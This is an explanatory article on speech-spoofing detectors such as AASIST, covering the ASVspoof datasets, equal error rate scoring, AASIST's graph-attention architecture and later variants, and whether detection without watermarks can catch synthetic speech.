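# Can spoofing detectors such as AASIST catch all synthetic speech without watermarks?

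## What spoofing detectors are for and how they are scored

A spoofing detector is a classifier that gives a speech recording a score, with higher scores meaning that a human is more likely to have spoken the words. Researchers call speech recorded from a human speaker *bona fide*, and speech that a machine made or altered and somebody presents as real *spoofed*. AASIST, a small neural network from 2021, is one such detector. It uses traces in the sound itself, so it doesn't need the maker of the speech to add a signal, as watermarking does. Older papers call detectors "countermeasures" because their only job then was to protect systems that check identity by voice.

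### How machines produce speech

*The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2025) describes the usual design of text-to-speech (TTS) software as a pipeline. A front-end first works out how the text should sound, for example by expanding "£1.99" into "one pound ninety nine" and deciding whether "read" is in the present or past tense. An acoustic model then predicts a compact representation of the sound, in many systems a mel spectrogram, which records how much energy the speech has in each frequency band over time. A *vocoder* turns the spectrogram into a waveform. In the newest systems, the acoustic model is a language model that produces discrete audio tokens instead of a spectrogram, and the decoder of a *neural codec* turns the tokens into sound. Neural codecs are learned audio compressors. Engineers designed most of them to store and transmit recordings, and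 later adopted them for speech synthesis. An older method, unit selection, uses no neural vocoder. It cuts recordings of a speaker into short pieces and joins them into new sentences.

Voice conversion (VC) starts from speech instead of text and returns the same words in another person's voice. An encoder, usually a speech recogniser or a similar model, extracts the words from the source recording and discards as much of the speaker's identity as it can. A decoder then generates speech from those words and a numerical description of the target voice. Pitch and timing carry both the words and the speaker's identity, so the separation is never complete and some of the source speaker's identity tends to remain in the output. The last stage is again a vocoder or a neural codec, so VC and TTS can leave similar traces.

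Voice cloning means making a synthetic voice from relatively little of a person's speech. King thinks the term probably comes from Junichi Yamagishi and collaborators, who built voices for people with motor neurone disease. One way to clone a voice is to train an existing TTS system a little further on recordings of the target. Another is "zero-shot" cloning, which gives an unmodified system a short sample of the target's speech at synthesis time and is now the most common approach in published research. Attackers therefore need less skill than they used to. Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues (2019) judged in *ASVspoof 2019* that synthesis and conversion attacks were generally beyond a lay person, but Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2025) described the same technology in *ASVspoof 5* as available to the layman.

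Detection is possible because the stages of a generator are imperfect. Most vocoders can reproduce a real recording almost perfectly from its own spectrogram, but in a TTS system the spectrogram comes from the acoustic model and is always slightly off. King concludes that all synthetic waveforms contain tell-tale artefacts, audible or not. That may well be right for current designs, but a particular detector may still miss the artefacts, especially when they come from an *unseen generator*, one with no samples in the detector's training data.

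### From protecting a machine to warning a listener

Speaker verification automatically checks a claimed identity by voice. For example, a bank's customer records a sample at enrolment, and the system compares each later call with it. According to King, researchers noticed early on that TTS from statistical models could defeat such systems very successfully, even though the speech was poor by modern standards. The generator and the verifier used much the same statistical model of a voice, so the verifier accepted the generator's output.

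A verifier compares voices and is designed to accept a close match, which includes a good copy, so a separate detector is needed. *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification* (Kinnunen, Delgado and colleagues, 2020) treats the detector as a gate in front of the verifier. The account holder should pass both. The detector should stop a machine-made copy of the account holder's voice, and the verifier should reject a stranger speaking in their own voice.

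*ASVspoof 2021* (Delgado, Evans and colleagues, 2021), the plan for that year's challenge, added a "deepfake" task for cases such as social media and forensics, where the attacker wants to fool a human listener. The classifier can be the same network as before, but there is no speaker verification system alongside it.

Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues (2018) point out in *t-DCF* that a spoof which sounds natural but does not resemble the account holder does little harm if the detector passes it, since a good speaker verifier will reject it anyway. Somebody who hears a clip online has no verifier to back up the detector, and often no sample of the supposed speaker to compare the clip with.

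The fakes that fool a speaker verifier may not be the ones that fool a listener. The ASVspoof 5 data include a crude unit-selection system, labelled A12, that joins speech sounds cut from recordings of the target and picks at random where several would fit. Wang and colleagues found that it got past their verifier more often than any other attack in the development set, although a program that predicts how good speech sounds to listeners could tell it from real speech with an error rate under 2%. Speech from Tacotron 2, a neural TTS system, had predicted quality closer to that of real speech but rarely got past the verifier. The quality ratings are predictions because a listening test on that scale would have cost too much. Evidence that a detector is good at protecting a bank is therefore not evidence that it is good at warning a listener, or vice versa.

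### The ASVspoof datasets

Much of the research on detectors uses data from ASVspoof, a series of open challenges that grew out of a conference session in 2013. The organisers release labelled recordings for training and development, then score every team on an evaluation set whose attacks are mostly or entirely new. The 2015 edition covered TTS and VC. The 2017 edition covered replay, in which an attacker plays a recording of the real speaker to the microphone. Later editions either kept replay as a separate task or left it out.

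Most of the older detectors, including AASIST, became known for their results on the 2019 edition. Its "logical access" part models telephone banking, with spoofed speech fed directly into the system rather than played through a loudspeaker. Wang and colleagues took the real speech from an earlier project's recordings of 107 English speakers in a hemi-anechoic chamber, a room built to suppress echoes. Six attack algorithms, A01 to A06, generate the spoofed speech for training and development, and thirteen, A07 to A19, generate it for evaluation. A16 uses the same algorithm as A04, and A19 the same as A06, so eleven of the thirteen are unseen during training and development. The evaluation set contains 7,355 real and 63,882 spoofed utterances, and none of its speakers appear in the training set. Human listeners could not tell some of the spoofed speech from real speech.

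All of this speech was clean, unlike real telephone calls and web clips. *ASVspoof 2021* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes how two tracks of the 2021 edition addressed this. The logical access track kept the thirteen evaluation attacks but sent both real and spoofed utterances over internet telephony, and in one condition over the public telephone network as well, with six codecs (conventional compression schemes such as GSM, not neural codecs). The new deepfake track compressed its recordings as mp3, m4a or ogg, in some cases using two formats in succession, as happens when somebody takes a clip from one site and uploads it to another. It also included speech from two earlier voice conversion contests, which raised the number of attack algorithms above 100 and added 26 real speakers from other sources. Neither track had new training data, so teams had to train on the clean speech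 of 2019, though they could compress it themselves.

For ASVspoof 5, which ran in 2024, Wang and colleagues replaced the studio recordings with speech from audiobooks that about 2,000 volunteers had read at home or in the office on their own equipment. Outside experts in speech synthesis contributed 32 attacks, with none shared between training, development and evaluation. To copy a voice, they had either about 20 minutes of the target's speech or at most about 30 seconds. The evaluation set includes telephone and web compression and, for the first time, a neural codec, Encodec. Since the organisers ran real recordings through Encodec too, a trace of neural coding does not prove that a recording in this dataset is synthetic.

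Seven of the evaluation attacks are *adversarial*. Each passes speech from a TTS or VC system through a filter that the attacker has tuned to raise the score that a chosen target model gives it. A18, A20 and A23 target AASIST, A27, A31 and A32 target a speaker verifier, and A30 applies one filter of each type.

ASVspoof 5 restarts the numbering at A01, which often causes confusion. The unit-selection system A12 described above is unrelated to A12 in ASVspoof 2019, which is a neural TTS system.

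| Dataset and part | TTS | VC | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 logical access, training and development | A01–A04 | A05, A06 | – |
| 2019 logical access, evaluation | A07–A12, A16 | A17–A19 | A13–A15 (VC applied to TTS speech) |
| 2021 logical access, evaluation | as in 2019 | as in 2019 | as in 2019 |
| 2021 deepfake, evaluation | from 2019 | from 2019 and two VC contests | from 2019 |
| ASVspoof 5, training | A01–A08 | – | – |
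| ASVspoof 5, development | A09–A12, A14 | A13, A15, A16 | – |
| ASVspoof 5, evaluation | A17, A19, A21, A22, A28, A29 | A24–A26 | A18, A20, A23, A27, A30–A32 (adversarial) |

Attacks A13 to A15 of ASVspoof 2019 are borderline cases. The database paper classifies them as VC, while Liu and colleagues classify them as TTS, so published averages for TTS and VC do not always cover the same attacks.

### Scores, thresholds and the equal error rate

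A detector's *score* becomes a decision only when somebody sets a *threshold*. The detector passes a recording as real if the score is above the threshold and flags it as fake otherwise. Two errors are possible. A *miss* is a spoofed recording that the detector passes as real, and a *false alarm* is a bona fide recording that it flags as fake. For a threshold *t*, the two rates are:

- miss rate = spoofed recordings with a score above *t* ÷ all spoofed recordings
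- false alarm rate = bona fide recordings with a score of *t* or less ÷ all bona fide recordings

Many ASVspoof papers use "miss" and "false alarm" the other way round. In Kinnunen and colleagues, for instance, a miss is a genuine customer the system rejects and a false alarm is an impostor it accepts, because a verifier is designed to detect the customer rather than the fake.

Raising the threshold trades misses for false alarms. The *equal error rate* (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two are equal, and it sums up the whole trade in one number. Suppose that a detector gives five real recordings the scores 9, 8, 7, 5 and 3, and five fakes the scores 6, 4, 2, 1 and 0. Three thresholds give these results:

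| Threshold | Fakes passed as real | Miss rate | Real recordings flagged | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 6, 4 | 40% | none | 0% |
| 4.5 | 6 | 20% | 3 | 20% |
| 6.5 | none | 0% | 5, 3 | 40% |

The two error rates are equal at a threshold of 4.5, so the EER is 20%. An EER of 0% would mean that every real recording scored above every fake, and an EER of 50% would mean that the detector did no better than random guessing.

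An EER can also exceed 50%. Suppose the labels on the same ten scores are swapped, so that the fakes have 9, 8, 7, 5 and 3. At the threshold of 4.5, the detector passes four of the five fakes and flags four of the five real recordings, so the EER is 80%. The scores separate the two groups as well as before, but fakes now tend to score higher than real speech. Someone who knew this could reverse every decision and bring the EER back to 20%.

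On the unit-selection attack A12 in ASVspoof 5, Wang and colleagues measured an EER of 78.90% for AASIST and 78.86% for RawNet2, another detector that works on the raw waveform. An EER above 50% means that a detector tends to score spoofed speech as more genuine than real speech. Reversing the decisions would not help a defender much, because the same AASIST model had an EER of 1.18% on another attack in the set, a neural TTS system, and a defender does not know in advance which attack a recording comes from. AASIST's EER over the whole development set was 17.83%, which does not show that its scores were reversed on one of the attacks.

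An EER depends on the real recordings as much as on the fake ones. The best system in the 2021 deepfake track, which included a hundred-odd attack algorithms, had an EER of 15.63%. Liu and colleagues recalculated the figure with different selections of recordings. When they set all the spoofed speech against real speech from the 2019 source only, the EER fell to 0.55%. With the same spoofed speech and real speech from the 2018 voice conversion contest, it was 23.39%. So this system's high EER was mostly due to unfamiliar real speech, which scored low enough to overlap with the fakes.

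The evaluator also sets the threshold for an EER after the test, using the correct labels, and the EER doesn't reflect how common fakes are or how much each error costs. Both matter to a bank, because almost all callers are genuine and a successful fraud may be far more expensive than an annoyed customer. The tandem detection cost function (t-DCF) scores the detector and the verifier as one system. It multiplies the rate of each error (rejecting the account holder, admitting a human impostor, admitting a spoof) by an assumed frequency for that type of caller and an assumed cost, then adds up the results. A spoof that gets past the detector therefore counts only if the verifier accepts it too. The organisers can also choose how to weight the errors. In 2021, they assumed that 5% of attempts were spoofs and that admitting one cost ten times as much as rejecting an account holder.

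The deepfake track has no verifier to pair with the detector, so Delgado and colleagues went back to the EER for that track, though they acknowledged that the ISO/IEC standards on biometric testing deprecate the measure.

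## How AASIST decides whether speech is real

Speech generators may leave traces in a narrow band of frequencies or in a short stretch of time, depending on the generator. In 2021, researchers usually covered many kinds of trace by running several detectors, each tuned to some of them, and combining their scores, which takes a lot of computation. *AASIST* (Jung, Heo and colleagues, 2021) instead combines the evidence inside a single network with about 297,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

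Much of AASIST's design comes from RawGAT-ST, which Tak, Jung and colleagues (2021) presented a few months earlier in *End-to-End Spectro-Temporal Graph Attention Networks for Speaker Verification Anti-Spoofing*. Both networks turn the waveform into a map of features, then turn the map into two graphs, one for frequency and one for time. They differ in how they merge the graphs.

### From waveform to feature map

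AASIST takes exactly 64,600 samples, about four seconds of audio at 16,000 samples a second. A shorter clip is repeated until it fills the window. For a longer clip, SpeechAntiSpoofingBenchmarks' *AASIST*, a copy of the released network for public benchmarking, uses the first 64,600 samples, as the original test code did. Fake speech that starts after ten seconds therefore never reaches the network unless the user splits the recording.

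The first layer is a bank of 70 sinc filters. Each is built from sinc functions (sin *x* ÷ *x*) and lets through only the frequencies between a lower and an upper cut-off. Each filter is 129 samples, or 8 milliseconds, long. The bands follow the mel scale, which approximates the ear's sense of pitch, so they are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. Tak and colleagues fixed the cut-offs in advance because learned cut-offs might fit the training data too closely.

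Each of the 70 filters spans 129 samples and fits into the clip at 64,472 positions, so the output has 70 rows and 64,472 columns. AASIST treats this output as an image, much like a spectrogram. It then keeps only the largest value in each 3-by-3 patch, which shrinks the image to 23 rows and 21,490 columns.

Six residual blocks follow. Each passes the image through two small convolutions, adds its input back to the result, then keeps the largest of every three neighbouring values in time. The first two blocks produce 32 channels and the other four produce 64. Each channel holds the values of one learned pattern at every position in the image. The final feature map *S* has 64 channels, 23 frequency bands and 29 time steps. One time step corresponds to 3⁷ = 2,187 samples, or about 0.14 seconds. By a count from the published code, these blocks hold about 211,000 of the network's 297,000 parameters,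 so most of the parameters come before any graph.

### Two graphs from one map

AASIST reduces the map in two ways:

- spectral features: f = max over time of |S|, which gives 23 bands × 64 channels
- temporal features: t = max over frequency of |S|, which gives 29 time steps × 64 channels

A click that lasts a tenth of a second in one band can therefore appear in the spectral features without its timing, and in the temporal features without its band. AASIST takes the absolute value because features can be negative, and a strongly negative one may be as informative as a strongly positive one.

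Each band becomes a node in the spectral graph and each time step a node in the temporal graph, and every node holds 64 numbers. Every pair of nodes in a graph has an edge, since nobody knows beforehand which pairs matter. The published code also adds a learned vector to each spectral node to mark its band, but it adds none to the temporal nodes, so the graph layers treat the 29 time steps as an unordered set. The convolutions have already captured local order, but the graph layers cannot directly represent that one event came a second before another.

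### Graph attention, with numbers

A graph attention layer updates each node with a weighted average of all the nodes in the graph. The formulas below combine those in the RawGAT-ST paper with the compact scoring rule in Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), *Graph Attention Design Choices Matter*, a study of a later version, AASIST2, that largely inherited its attention from AASIST. For nodes *i* and *j* with features hᵢ and hⱼ:

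- score: eᵢⱼ = aᵀ tanh(W(hᵢ ⊙ hⱼ))
- weight: αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ ÷ τ) ÷ Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ ÷ τ)
- weighted average: mᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ
- new node: oᵢ = SELU(BN(W₁mᵢ + W₂hᵢ))

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. Training sets the vector a and the matrices W, W₁ and W₂. The temperature τ, fixed at 2 in these first two graph layers, controls how even the weights are. BN (batch normalisation) rescales the values, and SELU scales positive values slightly and flattens negative ones.

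Take three nodes with two features each: h₁ = (1, 0), h₂ = (2, 1) and h₃ = (0, 1). To keep the arithmetic short, let W leave its input unchanged and let a = (4, 1). Node 1 then gets these weights:

| Other node | Product with node 1 | After tanh | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (itself) | (1, 0) | (0.76, 0) | 3.05 | 0.37 |
| 2 | (2, 0) | (0.96, 0) | 3.86 | 0.55 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.08 |

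The weighted average is 0.37 × (1, 0) + 0.55 × (2, 1) + 0.08 × (0, 1) = (1.47, 0.63). Node 2 contributes more than half, because nodes 1 and 2 both have a large first feature and most of the weight in a is on that feature. Node 3 shares no nonzero feature with node 1 but still contributes 8%, since the exponential is never zero.

The score of a pair is the same in both directions because h₁ ⊙ h₂ equals h₂ ⊙ h₁, but the weights differ because each node divides by its own total. Node 1 gives node 2 a weight of 0.55, while node 2 gives node 1 a weight of 0.36.

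A *graph pooling* layer then discards some of the nodes. It scores each node with a learned vector p, keeps the *k* nodes with the highest scores, and scales them:

- yᵢ = oᵢ · p
- kept node = oᵢ × sigmoid(yᵢ), where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1

Suppose W₁ and W₂ also leave their inputs unchanged, and ignore BN and SELU. The three nodes become (2.47, 0.63), (3.49, 1.64) and (1.00, 1.75). With p = (1, 0), their scores are 2.47, 3.49 and 1.00. A layer that keeps two nodes drops node 3 and multiplies node 1 by 0.92 and node 2 by 0.97.

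AASIST keeps 11 of the 23 spectral nodes and 20 of the 29 temporal ones, discarding the rest in a step called pooling. In RawGAT-ST, pooling mattered more than either kind of attention. Tak and colleagues measured an EER of 1.06% for the full RawGAT-ST on the ASVspoof 2019 evaluation data. The EER rose to 2.47% without pooling, 1.87% without the spectral attention block, and 1.13% without the temporal one.

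### Merging frequency and time

RawGAT-ST maps its spectral and temporal graphs to 12 nodes each and multiplies them entry by entry. Adding them instead gave an equal error rate (EER) of 1.15%, and concatenating them gave 1.23%. Jung and colleagues considered RawGAT-ST's method too crude because frequency bands and moments in time are different kinds of things. AASIST puts all 31 remaining nodes into one graph and adds an edge between every spectral node and every temporal node, so it can directly compute how relevant each band is to each moment.

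The layer that works on this mixed graph is the *heterogeneous stacking graph attention layer*, or HS-GAL. It first maps both kinds of node into a common feature space, using a separate learned projection for each kind. It then scores pairs as before, except that the vector a depends on the type of edge:

- aₛₛ for two spectral nodes
- aₜₜ for two temporal nodes
- aₛₜ for one of each, in either direction

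One vector is enough for both directions of a mixed edge because the entry-by-entry product is symmetric.

HS-GAL also has a *stack node*, which gathers information from all the other nodes and sends none back. In the published code, its features s change as follows:

- weight of node *i*: βᵢ = softmax over *i* of aₘᵀ tanh(Wₘ(hᵢ ⊙ s)) ÷ τ
- new stack node: s′ = U₁ Σᵢ βᵢ hᵢ + U₂ s

Softmax divides each exponential by the total of all the exponentials, as in the attention weights above. The stack node resembles the classification token in language models such as BERT, a placeholder whose final value summarises a whole text. Unlike the stack node, that token can also pass information to other positions in the text.

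The mixed graph goes through two parallel branches, each with two HS-GALs in a row. The second layer in a branch starts from the stack node that the first one produced. According to the paper, pooling follows every HS-GAL, but the published code pools only after the first one in each branch, which leaves 5 spectral and 10 temporal nodes. AASIST then merges the branches by taking the larger of the two values at every position:

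- G = max(G⁽¹⁾, G⁽²⁾) for the spectral and temporal nodes
- s = max(s⁽¹⁾, s⁽²⁾) for the stack node

Jung and colleagues call this the *max graph operation*. They intended each branch to learn a different group of artefacts, and the maximum to keep the stronger response. However, the architecture does not force the branches to specialise. They have the same structure and receive the same input, and at the start of training they differ only in their random initial values. *Interpreting Multi-Branch Anti-Spoofing Architectures* (2026) investigated AASIST3, a later version with four branches, because it was still unclear whether the branches had separate roles or were redundant.

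What remains is to turn the nodes into a score. AASIST takes the maximum and the average over the spectral nodes, does the same over the temporal nodes, and appends the stack node:

- z = [max|Gₛ|, mean Gₛ, max|Gₜ|, mean Gₜ, s]

Each of the five parts has 32 numbers, so z has 160. A final linear layer turns these numbers into two outputs, one for bona fide and one for spoofed. The released network uses the bona fide output as its score.

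### Training and the 2021 results

The filters are fixed, and training sets everything after them using labelled examples rather than a built-in definition of an artefact. The examples are 2,580 real and 22,800 spoofed clips from ASVspoof 2019, and six generators made the spoofed ones. This imbalance can push a network towards calling everything fake, so for RawGAT-ST, Tak and colleagues gave real clips nine times the weight of spoofed ones in the training objective. Training AASIST takes little computing power by current standards. Naver's *AASIST* (2021), the official code release, used a single NVIDIA V100 graphics card with about 16 GB of memory.

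Jung and colleagues trained each version three times from different random starting values (seeds). They tested them on the ASVspoof 2019 evaluation set, where most attacks come from generators that were not in the training data.

| Network | Parameters | Average EER | Best EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 297K | 1.13% | 0.83% |
| AASIST with one attention vector for all edge types | – | 1.44% | 1.37% |
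| AASIST without the two-branch maximum | – | 1.35% | 1.19% |
| AASIST without the stack node | – | 1.21% | 1.03% |
| RawGAT-ST, retrained by Jung and colleagues | 437K | 1.39% | 1.19% |
| AASIST-L | 85K | – | 0.99% |

The evidence for separate attention vectors is fairly good, since even the best run without them was worse than the average run with them. The evidence for the stack node is weak. Removing it raised the average error rate by only 0.08 percentage points, while AASIST's average and best runs are 0.30 points apart. With only three runs, such a small difference could be due to chance.

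The 0.83% EER that later papers usually quote is the best of the three runs. It was the lowest that Jung and colleagues could find for any single system on this data. SpeechAntiSpoofingBenchmarks got the same figure when it ran the released network on all 71,237 evaluation clips.

Still, AASIST's 2021 EER of 0.83% means that it missed about one fake in 120 at the EER threshold. Roughly 530 of the 63,882 spoofed clips passed as real, and about 61 of the 7,355 real clips were flagged as fake. The test conditions also favoured the detector, with clean speech, the same style of recording as in training, and a threshold set after the test.

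The errors were also spread very unevenly across attacks, so a low overall EER can hide an error rate several times higher on one generator than on the rest. Averaged over the three runs, the EER was 0.00% on A09, a text-to-speech system, and 3.40% on A18, a voice conversion system. The next hardest attack was A17, also voice conversion, at 1.52%. RawGAT-ST did slightly better than AASIST on both A17 and A18, so the new way of merging the graphs didn't help with the two hardest attacks.

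AASIST-L is a smaller version of AASIST with the same architecture and narrower layers. Jung and colleagues chose the layer sizes with population-based training, an automated search that trains many variants and carries the better ones forward. They ran seven generations of 30 experiments. The model has 85,306 parameters and takes up 332 kB, small enough that they thought it could run on embedded devices with some further compression. Its best EER was 0.99%, and the benchmark page for *AASIST-L* lists the same figure for the released version. A rival network in their comparison had over 24 million parameters but a higher EER of 1.77%, so size did not limit accuracy on this dataset.

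### What later systems mean by "AASIST"

In later papers, "AASIST" can refer to either of two detectors. One is the original checkpoint, the trained weights that Naver released in 2021. The other is a much larger detector that keeps AASIST's graph layers as its last stage, or *back end*, but replaces the *front end*, which turns audio into features. Good results for the larger detector therefore don't show how well the checkpoint performs, and the graph layers may still be useful even where the checkpoint performs poorly.

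*Automatic speaker verification spoofing and deepfake detection using wav2vec 2.0* (Tak, Todisco and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known of the larger detectors, often called SSL-AASIST. It replaces the 70 sinc filters with wav2vec 2.0 XLS-R, a model with about 300 million parameters, roughly a thousand times as many as AASIST. This *self-supervised front end* learned from unlabeled recordings in 128 languages, none of which contained spoofed speech. During pretraining, parts of each recording were masked, and the model learned to pick the right code for each masked part from a set of wrong ones. The idea was that a model with a broad knowledge of human speech would depend less on the quirks of six generators.

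XLS-R produces 1,024 numbers for every 20 milliseconds of audio, which gives 201 sets for a four-second clip. A linear layer reduces each set to 128 numbers, and the residual blocks process the result as if it were a spectrogram. After pooling, the feature map has 42 rows and 67 time steps. The rows are now learned features that aren't ordered from low to high frequency, so the "spectral" graph no longer represents frequency bands.

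Tak and colleagues also used weighted sums instead of maxima to produce the two graphs. A small convolutional network computes a weight for every position in the map, so a graph node can draw on many positions instead of only the strongest.

They trained on the clean 2019 data and tested on the two compressed 2021 tracks. The table gives the best EER of three runs after they added each change. "Augmentation" means distorting the training clips with artificial noise.

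| Version | 2021 logical access, sinc filters | 2021 logical access, wav2vec 2.0 | 2021 deepfake, sinc filters | 2021 deepfake, wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front end only | 11.47% | 6.15% | 21.06% | 7.69% |
| With weighted sums | 8.73% | 4.48% | 23.22% | 4.57% |
| With weighted sums and augmentation | 7.65% | 0.82% | 24.42% | 2.85% |

On the deepfake track, each addition made the sinc version worse and the wav2vec version better. On the logical access track, augmentation lowered the EER of both versions, but only by about one point for the sinc version, compared with a cut of more than four-fifths for the wav2vec version.

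To test how much of this improvement is due to AASIST, Tak and colleagues removed the residual blocks and replaced the graph layers with a much simpler back end of one pooling layer, one graph layer and one linear layer. The EER rose from 0.82% to 1.19% on the logical access track and from 2.85% to 4.38% on the deepfake track. The full back end lowered the EER by about a third compared with the simpler one, but most of the improvement over the sinc version came from the new front end and the augmentation.

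*Two Views, One Truth* (El Kheir, Das and colleagues, 2025) kept AASIST as the classifier and varied its input. With features from another wav2vec 2.0 model, XLSR-53, the EER on the ASVspoof 2019 evaluation set was 0.28%, a third of the original AASIST's best figure. With three kinds of hand-designed spectral features, it ranged from 4.63% to 13.35%. AASIST's accuracy depends on the front end because graph attention cannot recover traces that the front end discards.

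### Changing the graph layers

*Towards Scalable AASIST* (Viakhirev, Smirnov and colleagues, 2025) kept wav2vec 2.0 but replaced the custom attention in the AASIST layers after it with *multi-head attention*, the standard mechanism in language models. Learned projections turn each node into three vectors: a query, a key and a value. How well one node's query matches another's key determines the weight given to the other node's value. Several of these calculations, called heads, run in parallel. Spectral and temporal nodes have separate query and key projections, which replace the three attention vectors in HS-GAL. Because a node's query differs from its key, the score between two nodes can now differ by direction.

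They also objected to merging by maximum, because it discards any evidence that is not the strongest at its position and, during training, passes corrections back only to the winner. They used another attention layer instead. On ASVspoof 5, the EER changed as follows:

| System | EER on ASVspoof 5 |
|---|---|
| AASIST without a pretrained front end | 27.58% |
| With wav2vec 2.0, adjusted during training | 21.67% |
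| With wav2vec 2.0, kept frozen | 8.76% |
| Frozen, with multi-head attention | 8.43% |
| Frozen, with multi-head attention and learned merging | 7.93% |
| The same, with augmentation | 7.66% |

The frozen front end accounted for 18.82 points of the total drop of 19.92. Replacing the attention gained 0.33 points. Viakhirev and colleagues give one figure per step, so the random seed could explain a difference of that size, as with the stack node. It is safer to conclude that standard attention works about as well as the custom kind and is easier to run on ordinary hardware.

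The gap between the frozen and the adjusted front end is surprising because Tak and colleagues also adjusted theirs and got excellent results. A likely reason is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Tak and colleagues lowered it to 10⁻⁶ for the wav2vec experiments to avoid overfitting, while Viakhirev and colleagues trained at 10⁻⁴. Steps a hundred times as large may have overwritten what the model learned in pretraining.

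The effects of small changes to the attention formula are hard to predict. Wang and colleagues added optional branches to AASIST2's attention layers while keeping an XLS-R front end and the training procedure fixed. They averaged the results over five test sets and five seeds. Adding a branch with a trainable temperature cut the average EER by 16.1% relative to the unchanged system. A branch that joined two nodes end to end instead of multiplying them also lowered the average EER when added alone. With both branches, the average EER was 25.6% higher than with neither.

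Firc, Staněk and colleagues (2026), in *SpAArSIST*, instead asked how much of the back end they could remove. They noticed that public versions of AASIST use a temperature of 100 for the stack node. Tak's code for SSL-AASIST, for instance, sets τ to 2 in the first graph layers and to 100 in the HS-GALs. In the three-node example above, a temperature of 2 gave weights of 0.37, 0.55 and 0.08. At 100, the same scores give 0.34, 0.34 and 0.33, which is almost a plain average. At this temperature, attention hardly favors any node unless the scores are very large.

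SpAArSIST selects nodes in a simpler and stricter way. Instead of scoring nodes with a learned vector, it ranks them by magnitude, the square root of the sum of their squared features, and keeps the largest. The preferred version keeps 30% of the nodes at each pooling step in training and 10% in use, while the standard back end keeps half. Firc and colleagues also tried replacing the stack node's attention with a plain average. In models trained to keep 30% of the nodes, this changed none of the error rates they report. In the standard model, which keeps half, it raised the EER on ASVspoof 5 from 4.49% to 5.31%, so the attention evidently still helped there.

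The preferred version needs 20.7% less back-end computation than standard AASIST. Its EER on ASVspoof 5 is somewhat worse (5.05% versus 4.49%), but it did better on recordings from outside ASVspoof.

A simpler comparison in the same paper better shows what AASIST itself contributes. Firc and colleagues replaced the graph layers with an average of the wav2vec features over time, which adds no parameters to the pooling stage. The EER on ASVspoof 5 was 4.72%, only 0.23 percentage points higher than with an AASIST back end of 611,800 parameters.

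## Three answers to whether detection is enough

The best AASIST descendants described above have error rates of roughly 5% on ASVspoof 5. Whether that is good enough depends on what else could catch the remaining fakes, and on what people want a detector to achieve. Some TTS developers have pointed to detection as their main technical safeguard. Others also want the makers of synthetic speech to mark it at its source, usually with a *watermark*, an inaudible signal that a matching decoder can recognise. A third answer is that neither method settles much about misinformation, because knowing how a recording was made doesn't tell a listener whether its content is true.

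### Detection without the maker's help

The main attraction of detection is that it requires nothing from the maker of the speech. A detector can therefore examine speech from generators that predate watermarking or whose developers have no interest in it.

This is a large advantage with open-weight generators, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. Arata and Kurihara (2026), for instance, published the code and weights of a voice-cloning system with their *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report*. They urge people who build products with it to consider watermarking, but they can't make anyone do it. A detector works the same way whether or not the user adds a watermark.

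Public weights also help defenders, who can use them to produce as many labelled fakes as a detector needs for training. Retraining AASIST takes little compute, since a single graphics card was enough for the original. *Augmentation through Laundering Attacks for Audio Spoof Detection* (2024) describes a version retrained on the ASVspoof 5 training set plus extra data that imitated *laundering*, the processing that an attacker may apply to a fake to hide its traces. Defenders can also generate training data with commercial voice-cloning services. King expects low-effort fakes from these services to be "readily detectable", since they come from a known model.

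Detectors may miss speech from a generator that none of them was trained on. People who think detection is enough can reasonably reply that a detector should learn what real speech is like rather than what fakes are like, because human vocal tracts don't change when a company releases a new model. King describes several detectors of this kind, known as *one-class* methods. An early one, from 2013, learned from real speech alone, although tuning it still required some fakes. King considers a 2025 system by Ye and colleagues the best so far on the ASVspoof tasks of 2019 and 2021. It trains on fakes too, but it draws a tight boundary only around the real speech and pushes everything else away, without assuming that the fakes resemble each other.

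However, real speech varies too. In the 2021 deepfake track, unfamiliar real recordings accounted for most of the best system's error rate. A tight boundary around the real speech in one training set could exclude much real speech from elsewhere, so a one-class detector may just trade misses for false alarms.

Some TTS developers have cited detectability when discussing the risks of their own systems. Kharitonov, Vincent and colleagues at Google introduced SPEAR-TTS in *Speak, Read and Prompt* (2023). The system can copy a voice from three seconds of speech, and listeners rated its output 4.96 out of 5 for quality and naturalness, compared with 4.92 for real recordings. The team acknowledged that people could use it for impersonation. As "an initial step" towards safeguards, they reported that a classifier could tell its output from real speech with 82.5% accuracy, and they left watermarking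 for later.

The classifier was a convolutional network that took one second of a spectrogram at a time, moving forward a quarter of a second each step, and averaged its predictions over the clip. Kharitonov and colleagues reused a classifier for speech from AudioLM, the earlier system that SPEAR-TTS extends, and had not trained it on SPEAR-TTS. They tested it on pairs of clips made from recordings in LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. In one clip, SPEAR-TTS spoke the text. The other was the original recording passed through SoundStream, the neural codec that SPEAR-TTS uses to produce sound. Half of the clips were synthetic, so guessing would have given an accuracy of 50%.

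The test was harder because the real speech had also been through the SoundStream codec, so the classifier couldn't succeed just by recognising the codec. It presumably detected something about the tokens that the language models generated. That is encouraging for detection, especially as listeners had rated the synthetic speech as highly as real speech, though they were rating the quality of other clips and hadn't been asked to spot fakes. The test was easy in another respect, because SPEAR-TTS uses the same two kinds of token and the same type of codec as AudioLM, so it was an unseen generator only in a narrow sense.

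An accuracy of 82.5% is also not very high. It means 175 wrong answers in 1,000 clips, and it doesn't show how many were misses and how many were false alarms. Kharitonov and colleagues called this reliable detection, which seems generous, although they expected that the result could be improved.

In *VALL-E 2*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) presented a Microsoft system as the first to match human speech in zero-shot voice cloning. They wrote in their safety statement that "it is possible to build a detection model" for its output, but gave no error rate. They added that any real-world version for new speakers should include such a model and a procedure to make sure that the speaker approves. The statement doesn't mention watermarks. Chen and colleagues had no plans to release VALL-E 2. Meta also withheld its Voicebox model, but reported an effective detector for it.

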